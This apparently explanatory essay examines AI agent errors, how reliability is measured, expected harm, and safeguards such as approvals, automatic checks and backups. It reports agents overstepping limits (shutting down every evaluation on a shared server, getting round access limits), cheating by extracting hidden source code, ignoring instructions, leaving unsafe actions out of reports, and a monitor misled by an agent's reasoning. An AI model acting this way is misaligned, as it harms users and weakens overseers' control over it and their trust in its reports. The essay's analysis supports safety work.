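The original researchers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to find a way to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer match what the model was built to handle. It considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after weak tests. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours building a case that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours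 of open-ended exploration and stopped after five.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

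Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to make their papers look better, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. This makes the two papers unusually clear examples of competence failure. The papers did no harm because their readers knew the questions better than almost anyone. A research manager who knew less might have seen working code, reproducible results and a firm conclusion, and cancelled a project that deserved more time.

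Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had found no answer. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their interpretation. However, when the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures appeared. That agent did find a better dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best idea. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

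### Claude's office shop

Running a shop requires a wider range of judgment than writing a research paper. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

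For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic gave it a web browser, customer-tracking software and a display of what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic considers that requirement one of the most useful changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

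Claudius still did badly when people proposed something unusual. An engineer asked whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash, an AI agent that Anthropic had made Claudius's boss, responded enthusiastically. It looked up wholesalers and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A human shopkeeper might not have known about the law either, but would probably have questioned whether an office snack shop should bet on onion prices.

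When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum.

Anthropic had hoped that Cash would make the business more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic noticed that they shared many blind spots.

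Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agents for fun, so an ordinary shop would probably have fewer such incidents. The agents also could not pay suppliers without a person's approval, which limited what their mistakes could cost. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, some of the bad deals resemble the way chatbots flatter users, and better business sense alone would not prevent them.

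### Dai's worry about philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long worried that AI systems may become very good at engineering and persuasion before they are competent at philosophy, including ethics. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. These might include which beings matter morally and whether people should ever make their present values permanent.

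Dai lists several ways this could go well. People could answer the questions in advance, or work out how philosophical reasoning works and build that into AI. AI systems could learn philosophy from people. Humanity could also pause technological progress for a very long period of reflection, or build AI systems that defer to their users and keep them safe until philosophy has made enough progress. He thinks something is likely to go wrong with each of these, given competition and the difficulty of coordinating.

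Good intent would not be enough to prevent the problem. Suppose a government asks an intent-aligned AI system to help it preserve the nation's values forever. The system might be able to do this very effectively without recognising why the government would later regret it.

In a 2024 post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai explained why philosophy might lag. Image generators then often drew hands with four or six fingers in otherwise excellent pictures, partly because their training data contained few clear examples of hands. Dai expected developers to solve this eventually, since they could take more photographs and anyone can recognise a bad hand. Image generators have since become much better at hands. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, but nobody can produce more of it quickly, and it is hard to tell whether a new argument is progress.

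The judgment that agents need at work is easier to test than philosophy but harder to test than code. A coding agent finds out in seconds whether its program runs. Learning whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months. If an agent wisely decides not to delete a folder, usually nobody finds out that the decision mattered. Training can therefore give a model far more feedback on its code than on its judgment.

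Ethics is an extreme case. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that forecasters can practise on short-term predictions and see how they turned out, whereas ethical claims never get such a test. Researchers can observe that people have come to agree on an ethical question, but agreement does not prove them right. Dai adds a commercial reason for the lag: developers may spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it.

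### Whether judgment will catch up

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post doubted that AI would widen the gap. People are already much better at technology than at philosophy, so the commenter thought AI might have more room to improve on them in philosophy. The commenter called these intuitions extremely fragile.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) gives another reason for optimism. The philosopher Williamson believes that philosophy is a science much like the others and advances through many small contributions. If he is right, AI systems that can automate mathematics and physics should be able to automate philosophy too. The post still considers Dai more likely to be right. A reply to it notes that philosophy has nothing comparable to the formal, if imperfect, accounts of good reasoning in mathematics and science.

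Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of philosophy by default. He thinks it will be harder to get AI systems to use this ability in ways that people would endorse. He thinks most philosophical mistakes are not permanent disasters, and that an AI system could often ask when it was unsure. He makes an exception for manipulation, because people will be working with AI systems that are able to manipulate them before anyone has settled exactly what counts as manipulation. These systems may therefore need good ethical judgment early.

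Some evidence suggests that developers can improve practical judgment. Claudius made fewer bad deals once it had to follow a procedure. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round barriers far less often than its predecessor. But developers can't count good research ideas the way they can count how often an agent gets round a barrier. When Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend longer exploring, the agents acknowledged the instruction and then ignored it. More reasoning improved the agents' papers, but not enough.

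AI reviewers might eventually provide the feedback that research lacks, since developers could train agents to satisfy them. The reviewers in this experiment reliably rejected weak drafts, but both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. If they could not, agents trained to satisfy them would learn to write papers that only look good.

Dai has the same concern about philosophy. In a comment on his 2024 post, he wrote that almost nobody trusts today's AI systems to do philosophy because they are obviously bad at it. If they seemed to improve much more than they had, many more people might trust them, and it could be hard to persuade those people to stop.

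## Whether mistakes become rarer or more costly as AI improves

When an AI system improves, people usually give it more to do. Total harm can then rise even though the system makes fewer mistakes. It depends on four numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × average damage

The last number is the average damage from an error that nobody catches in time.

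Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a month and get one in 100 wrong. Staff catch three-quarters of the errors, and each error they miss costs $100, so the expected harm is $250 a month. A better model then gets only one action in 1,000 wrong. The company delegates 100,000 actions a month to it, but staff have less time to check each one and now miss half of the errors. The error rate has fallen tenfold, but the agents take a hundred times as many actions and staff miss twice the share of errors, so the expected harm is $5,000 a month, twenty times as much as before.

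The company may still be happy with this, because it gets a hundred times as much work done and the harm per action has dropped from 25 cents to 5 cents. Its customers may be less happy if they bear the damage.

Harm falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than the other three numbers combined grow by. In this example, they grow 200-fold, so the new model would have to get fewer than one action in 20,000 wrong. The company could also delegate fewer actions. At 5,000 a month, the harm would be the same as before, and at 2,000 it would be $100. Or it could keep delegating all 100,000 actions and bring the harm back to $250 by letting through only one error in 40.

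OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent from March to October, so failures fell from 77 to 54 per cent. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents' working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If the two changes covered the same period and these tasks were typical, the agents produced about eight times as much failed work as before. This estimate is crude, since researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, and it doesn't measure harm, since most failed research tasks waste money without harming anyone.

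### Why mistakes should become rarer

The hopeful view, that mistakes become rarer as AI improves, follows from Christiano's definition of alignment. An intent-aligned system is trying to help, so learning more about the world or its principal should make it more reliable. It should also get better at recognising when to ask and at repairing its own errors. A system with the wrong aim might use the same skills to pursue that aim more effectively.

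Evidence suggests that AI systems become more reliable as they become more competent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 METR paper, attributes growth in the length of tasks AI can handle mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. It was also much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported, which should help people catch the errors that remain.

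### Why total harm may grow anyway

An agent that can only suggest commands cannot delete a database, but after a few months of good performance its owner may let it run them. The same error can then do far more damage. In the meltdown study, more capable models also showed more of some unsafe behaviours, such as getting round access limits.

People also tend to supervise AI less closely as it improves. According to iXBT's article, by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, which is too many for anyone to follow closely. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a better system has already removed the obvious ones.

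People give better systems harder tasks. Once they can trust an agent with an hour's work, they try it on a day's work. Its error rate on any particular task may fall every year while the error rate users experience stays about the same.

Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to clear out old files each night, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of deleting the wrong folder. If the errors are independent, about one company loses its files on an average night. If every copy has the same flaw and something triggers it one night in 1,000, all 1,000 companies lose their files at once about every three years. The average number of errors is the same, but a hosting firm that can restore one customer's files in a day may not be able to do so for 1,000 customers at once.

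Shared errors also make it harder for AI systems to check each other, as happened in Anthropic's office shop, and they make a vote among copies a weak remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Using a different model may not help enough, because *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become larger and more capable.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

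The main question in *The Hot Mess of AI* is whether a single model fails in the same way each time. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

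error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, both summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

Suppose an agent can either archive a folder or delete it, and archiving is correct. If it deletes the folder every time, its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. If it deletes the folder one time in ten, its incoherence is 0.9 on the squared-error version of the measure, one of three that the researchers tried. With one question and two options, this version equals the share of right answers. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model is often wrong or badly confused.

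The difference between the two kinds of error still matters for harm. A tester who thinks of the right situation will find a consistent error on the first try, but if she misses it, every copy of the system will make the same error in that situation. An error that appears in one run out of ten can survive several tests, but it won't affect all the copies at once, and a second attempt will probably expose it.

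Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes, all of which are now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

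In all these settings, models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, though the two were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

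Averaging ten answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. Agents often cannot average over attempts, because an action such as deleting a folder takes effect the first time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, however, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the training objective were badly specified.

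### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

The paper drew criticism within days. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that its framing conflates this definition with the word's ordinary meaning. He also thinks no result from its experiments could have supported its conclusions about future alignment problems. A commenter on the post asked how agents could be growing more incoherent while the industry celebrates how long they can now stay on task.

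*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* makes a more technical objection, that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results, so the experiments cannot settle what the models are like. The Hot Mess researchers do not seem to have published a reply to either critique, though the current version of their paper uses the term "error-incoherence", which is harder to confuse with everyday incoherence.

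The critics are right that the measure can't support such a broad conclusion. Bias and variance do not correspond to wrong aims and honest mistakes. An agent that always mistakes "orders_copy" for test data has an incoherence of 0, even if it means well. Anthropic's research model drew the wrong conclusion about the internet in 75 per cent of replays, which would give it an incoherence of only 0.25. A model that wanted to sabotage its owner but tried in only one run out of 100 would score 0.99. The paper does still give a reason to doubt that making models larger will be enough to make them behave consistently.

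### Two years of small gains in reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for improvements over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four parts, with twelve measures between them:

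- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are.

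To measure how consistent the results were, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.) An agent that improves from always failing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, because its owner can no longer predict whether it will succeed.

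Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in the general tasks. Agents usually handled faulty tools well, but many still did worse when only the wording of a request changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Safety improved more. The newest models broke far fewer rules in customer service, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, which correspond to two of the four numbers in the expected-harm formula. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that is safe 99 per cent of the time and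 catastrophic the rest.

The confidence results matter most for catching errors. Calibration improved noticeably, but on the general tasks the agents did not get better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, and some of the newest models were worse at it. The agents' confidence is therefore still little help to a person who has time to check one answer in ten and must choose which one.

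These findings come from two sets of tasks, each run with only one software setup, and an AI judged safety. They don't contradict METR's claim that reliability has grown, because METR counts any rise in the success rate as greater reliability, while Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from the success rate.

### Success half the time and success 80 per cent of the time

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times out of five.

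METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and put its 50 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives its 80 per cent horizon as about four hours. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent therefore cuts the length of task at least fourfold.

Most owners of a live database would want a success rate much higher than 80 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR reports no 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the type of curve METR uses still held at 99 per cent, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of four hours would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of up to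 about ten minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

The same page explains that a 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again or asking another copy could help only with the mixed group.

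METR warns that its estimates of 50 per cent horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, because the newest models can do nearly all the tasks it used. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer.

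The trend in time horizons is more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, while errors in the human completion times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3. But each tenfold increase in task length may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

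Horizons are much shorter in real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for vague requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people new to a project, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks.

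A time horizon is also a poor measure of damage. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself lists "unpunishing" among the ways its tasks differ from real ones, since very few of them punish mistakes. An agent could damage something on the way to a correct answer without affecting its score.

In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. If success rates rise mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, the remaining errors will be concentrated in work where people also struggle to catch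 them.

### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, calls the model Anthropic's best-aligned so far "by a significant margin". The card also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any that Anthropic had released.

Anthropic explains in its risk report on Mythos Preview that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that its skill in software and security makes it better at working around restrictions. It could still take worrying steps to get past an obstacle. *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes a case in which a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation on a shared server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, which it could do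 only because it had access to the server.

According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, the rate of destructive actions fell from 25 per cent to 0.8 per cent over two generations, roughly a thirtyfold drop. If the rate fell as much in ordinary use, expected harm from such actions would rise only if the other three numbers together grew more than thirtyfold. That is possible, given how fast companies are expanding their use of agents, but Anthropic's statement does not establish it. The statement also covers alignment-related risk as a whole, including the chance that a model acts on aims of its own, so it is not an estimate of harm from honest mistakes.

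### What incident counts can show

The number of reported incidents is an imperfect measure of whether harm is growing, because it depends on how many errors people notice and report, as well as on how much people use AI and how often it errs.

Suppose reported incidents triple in a year while agents do eleven times as much work. If people notice and report the same share of errors as before, the error rate has fallen by almost three-quarters. If they report only half that share because such errors no longer surprise them, the rate has fallen by less than half. Without knowing how much work the agents did, no one could tell from the incident count whether the error rate had fallen at all.

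News coverage also distorts the counts. In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist wrote about an OpenAI agent that had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A similar purchase would probably not make the news now. Counts can also rise because someone starts looking for mistakes, as happened when Anthropic went through its old test runs.

Running different models on the same tasks avoids some of these problems. When OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks with two models, the newer one received fewer than half as many flags, and neither extra use nor better reporting could explain the difference. But such a test measures only the error rate, not whether people will give the newer model wider permissions or check its work less.

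Aviation has better statistics because airlines record their flight hours and crashes are hard to hide. The US Federal Aviation Administration can therefore aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that Rabanser and colleagues cite as a model. To get similar statistics for AI agents, companies would have to publish how many actions their agents take, and researchers would have to count harms that are hard to miss, such as deaths or long outages. Break-ins would be a poor harm to count, since at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

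## Safeguards that keep a mistake from causing harm

Two of the four numbers in the expected-harm formula, the share of errors not caught and the average damage, depend mostly on the systems around an agent. A company that can't reduce its agent's errors can still catch more of them in time, or make the damage easier to repair.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

The simplest safeguard is to withhold access that the job doesn't need. If an agent that cleans up a test system has a password that works only there, it can't delete a live database elsewhere, even if it mistakes that database for part of the test system.

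This works only if the test system contains nothing but test data. In the "orders_copy" case, it also contained customers' real orders, so a password for the test system would have been enough to erase them. Agents can also find access that nobody meant to give them, as happened at PocketOS. And an agent whose job is to delete old records needs permission to delete, which it could use on the wrong records.

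For such jobs, a company can require a person to confirm any irreversible action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests sorting actions by risk. The agent would take harmless actions alone, ask before taking risky ones and never take certain others. Requests for confirmation might be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents running on its models and classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. But a Claude model did the classifying, often with little context. A deletion is irreversible only if no one has kept a copy, which the command itself doesn't show.

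### People who approve without reading

Asking a person to approve an action helps only if the person thinks before answering. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

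A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

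The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than the owner of a live database. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its own product. But other evidence also indicates that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a careful user can't judge it from the request.

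People are more critical of some other requests. For example, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This fits the advice in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of asking only about individual commands.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated work because they thought people were unreliable, then relied on people to supervise the automation and take over when it failed. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the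 skills they need for an emergency when they stop practising them. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called supervising it "an impossible task", because the operator has no good way to tell which decisions are wrong.

The most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. A developer whose agent has written all his code for a year would struggle to repair it in an emergency. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

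Experienced users of Claude Code are less likely than new users to approve each action. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Watching can catch a mistake that unfolds over an hour, but a person is too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

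### Automatic checks and limits

Software can check every command without tiring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning could persuade it to approve an action it should block. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a similar way.

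The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study with testers. It blocked 83 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped while trying to help, missing about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. After a block, the agent may look for a safer method, but three blocks in a row or 20 in a session bring in a person.

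The check also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, because that output could contain hidden instructions from an attacker. This makes some honest mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a user tells the agent to delete "orders_copy", and the agent has just seen output showing that customers are still placing orders there. The check would receive only a command that matches the user's request. Giving the check selected facts can help. For example, it now receives a report on the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

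Limits on speed and volume require no judgment. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds would have deleted only about 0.2 per cent of them if the system had required confirmation after the first 100. But such a limit can't stop a single command from erasing a whole database.

### DeepMind's four mitigations

Shah and colleagues propose four ways to reduce harm from AI mistakes. One is to make the systems more capable. This assumes that the systems can get the information they lack, and that people don't respond by delegating so much more to them that total harm rises.

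Another safeguard is to keep AI out of situations where a few actions could cause extreme harm. Shah and colleagues think such situations are rare, and cite the agreement between the leaders of the US and China that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This safeguard works only if people can recognise these situations in advance and will accept the disadvantages of not using AI in them. Shah and colleagues worry that military competition could lead countries to deploy AI despite the risks.

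They also recommend shields, which check that an action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system for cooling data centres used one to stay within safe operating limits. Engineers can specify such limits in advance, but nobody can write an exact rule for which files a user would miss. Claude Code's check therefore has to rely on a model's judgment, which can also be wrong.

Finally, developers can deploy a system in stages, as self-driving car companies have done, moving to higher stakes as they find and fix problems. The early stages may not reveal the problems that matter later, because a trial can miss rare errors and may reveal little about different kinds of tasks.

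### Repairing the damage

A backup protects data only if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company kept separate off-site copies. Delaying permanent deletion can also make an otherwise irreversible command easy to undo.

Backups help less when nobody notices the mistake. If an agent corrupts a few records each night and the company keeps 30 days of backups, after two months every copy will contain errors. Prompt reports from the agent would help, but Jha and colleagues found that agents often leave unsafe actions out of their final reports. A log that the tools write automatically records actions whether or not the agent reports them, but only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* recorded or audited their agents' actions.

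Restoring files won't help if an agent has sent private data to the wrong people. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents could repair a wider range of damage. They asked people with programming skills to compare repair plans and explain their preferences. They used the answers to draw up eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness, avoiding new harm and respecting the user's choices. Other participants then used these criteria to compare 1,130 pairs of plans.

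People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. In scenarios about mental-health support, they put more weight on good communication and consulting the user. Pairs of raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.15 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so there may be no single best way to repair many kinds of damage.

Li and colleagues then built 50 tasks on a Linux desktop in which the harm had already happened. In one, the agent had posted employees' private information in a public workplace chat channel. The agent had 15 or 50 steps to limit the damage, and people judged which of two attempts was better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, did poorly without help, and the researchers describe its repairs as slow and unsafe. In another version, a small model trained on the human ratings chose the best of ten plans before the agent began. The judges preferred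 this version to the unaided one an estimated 67 per cent of the time.

These comparisons don't show how often either version fully repaired the damage. The agent was also told in the tasks that something had gone wrong, but after an honest mistake, an agent may not know there is anything to repair.

### When safeguards add to the danger

Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system safer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Small faults that would be harmless alone can then combine into a disaster.

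A safeguard adds another part to a system, and that part can interact with the others in ways that cause harm. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that designers had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit. It blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, an indicator light led operators to think that a valve was shut, but the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to shut it. Coolant escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

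A backup program for an agent's work might similarly need a password to the live data, and the agent could find that password. Safeguards can also fail together. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Using the testers as well as the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People who know that an automatic check is running might read the requests even less carefully.

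Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying organisations that did complex, dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety to constant training, overlapping responsibilities, and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation and people reported their own mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on shore while the crew searched, and praised him at a ceremony the next day.

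Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls behind a safety record that looked excellent from outside, and the organisations involved had often failed to learn from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

The Berkeley findings still suggest useful habits, such as rewarding an agent in training for reporting damage promptly. But a carrier crew trains together for months, while a small company may start using an agent in an afternoon. Perrow's emphasis on coupling is probably more useful to that company. For example, holding deleted data for a week gives people time to notice a mistake and adds much less complexity than another layer of review.

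### Which safeguards need good intent

Narrow permissions, volume limits and independent backups can contain an honest mistake, an overeager shortcut or deliberate sabotage, because they don't depend on the agent's intent. A capable saboteur would, however, look harder for a way around them. An automatic check can also block a harmful command whatever the motive, but an agent that wanted to deceive the check could disguise the command.

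An agent will ask when unsure only if it cares whether it is about to do something unwanted. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. Permissions and backups are most valuable for errors an agent makes confidently, since even a well-meaning agent won't ask about those.

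Honest reporting and repairs by the agent itself also require good intent. Staged deployment partly requires it, because a well-meaning system has no reason to hide its errors during a trial, while a system with other aims could behave well until it had access to something important.

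## Whether an honest mistake is an alignment failure

Backups and narrow permissions limit the damage whatever an agent was trying to do. Other remedies depend on the cause, and researchers disagree about which causes count as alignment failures. If an agent deletes live orders by honest mistake, some would say it has an alignment problem, while others would call it aligned but bad at its job. They could agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about the label, but the label influences which problems researchers work on and whom people expect to fix them.

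### Judging a system by its intent

Under Christiano's definition, an honest mistake is not an alignment failure, because the system was trying to do what its principal wanted. For example, a chess program that loses to mediocre players is still trying to win, insofar as it tries to do anything, so correcting its aims would not improve it.

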